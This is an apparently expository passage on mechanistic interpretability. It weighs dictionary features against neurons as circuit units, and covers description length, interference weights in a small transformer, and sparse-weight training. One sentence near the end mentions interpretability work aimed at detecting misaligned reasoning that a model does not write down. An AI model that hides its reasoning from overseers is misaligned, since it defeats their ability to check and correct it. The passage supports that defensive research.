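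Describing the dictionary takes many more bits than choosing features from it. Anyone who has the model already has its neurons, but each feature in Llama has a direction with 4,096 entries. At 8 bits per entry, a single direction takes 32,768 bits, about 12 times as many as choosing all 200 features. But one dictionary can serve thousands of circuits, so counting all of its bits against one circuit would be unfair. And someone reading a circuit reads the labels, not the directions, so the relevant measure for that person may be the length of an accurate label. By that measure, a neuron that takes three sentences to describe could add more to a circuit's description than a feature that takes three words.

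Some newer methods build a penalty of this kind into training. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into components that add up to the original weights. It favours solutions in which few components are active on any input and each component is simple, meaning that it spans as few weight matrices and dimensions as possible. A similar score for circuits would count the number of nodes and the complexity of each one. It would also rule out the dictionary with a feature for every data point, since that dictionary is as long as the data, even though its circuits are tiny.

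### Interference between features

Virtual weights are the direct connections between units through the residual stream. Virtual weights between features could be misleading even if a dictionary had no error, no splitting and a clear label for every feature, because overlapping directions connect even unrelated features.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how common interference weights are in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They define an interference weight as a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. They replaced the model's MLP layer with transcoder features plus an error term, then computed all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits, about 331 million in total.

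The clearest example of a weight that a better dictionary couldn't remove is the largest virtual weight from the input token "IN" directly to the output. It promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, and whenever it affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, whose meanings are known, so no dictionary is involved.

To sort the weights, Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove a weight, and effectiveness, which is how much the weight changes the output whether or not the change is good. If $a$ is the vector of a weight's contributions to the logits and $p$ the model's output probabilities, effectiveness is

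$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

The variance counts each token according to its probability. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 0.5$, while doing the same for a token with probability 0.001 gives about 0.002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely.

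Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but it left about 100 million weights for a one-layer model. From a sample, Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4 percent of all the virtual weights would account for 90 percent of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, almost three times the original model's parameter count.

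They conclude that removing interference won't be enough to describe the whole model sparsely, and that a different set of units may be needed. For example, the model might group tokens by language or part of speech, in which case a few connections between groups could replace many between individual tokens.

Interference is less of a problem for circuits found on particular prompts, because a connection contributes nothing when the unit at its source is inactive. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. Interference also doesn't give neurons an advantage, since neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream too. In Turner and colleagues' experience, weights between features are generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons.

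### Training the model to have small circuits

Researchers can also try to prevent these problems while training the language model. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, and the researchers found a circuit for each task by learning which parts they could remove. Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models had a better trade-off.

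The circuits are made of the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features, so they avoid reconstruction error, splitting and differences between SAE training runs. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by researchers on the project, a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day. To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the activations outside it with their averages over general training text. This test is stricter than the one in the agreement studies, which averaged over the task's own sentences and so preserved whatever those sentences have in common.

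The post also acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. Drori repeated the work and found that the circuits can be small and readable but unfaithful to what the model computes. Making circuits smaller while keeping the loss low therefore doesn't guarantee that they are faithful, even in a model trained for the purpose. Because these models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, their circuits also don't show whether features or neurons are the better unit in the models people use.

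Another approach leaves the language model unchanged but trains a cross-layer transcoder with most of its virtual weights masked, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This directly targets interference, and it would make circuits easier to follow if the remaining connections match what the model does.

How quickly dictionaries improve will depend partly on who works on them. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that, over the previous year, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts. It had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team will also study models at other levels of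 abstraction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These decisions don't show whether features or neurons are better circuit units. Finding the cause of one incident may require only a few units that respond to the right thing, while most of the faults described above matter more for a complete account of a behaviour. But the two companies trained many of the dictionaries in these comparisons, including Gemma Scope and the largest cross-layer transcoders, so their decisions may delay better ones.
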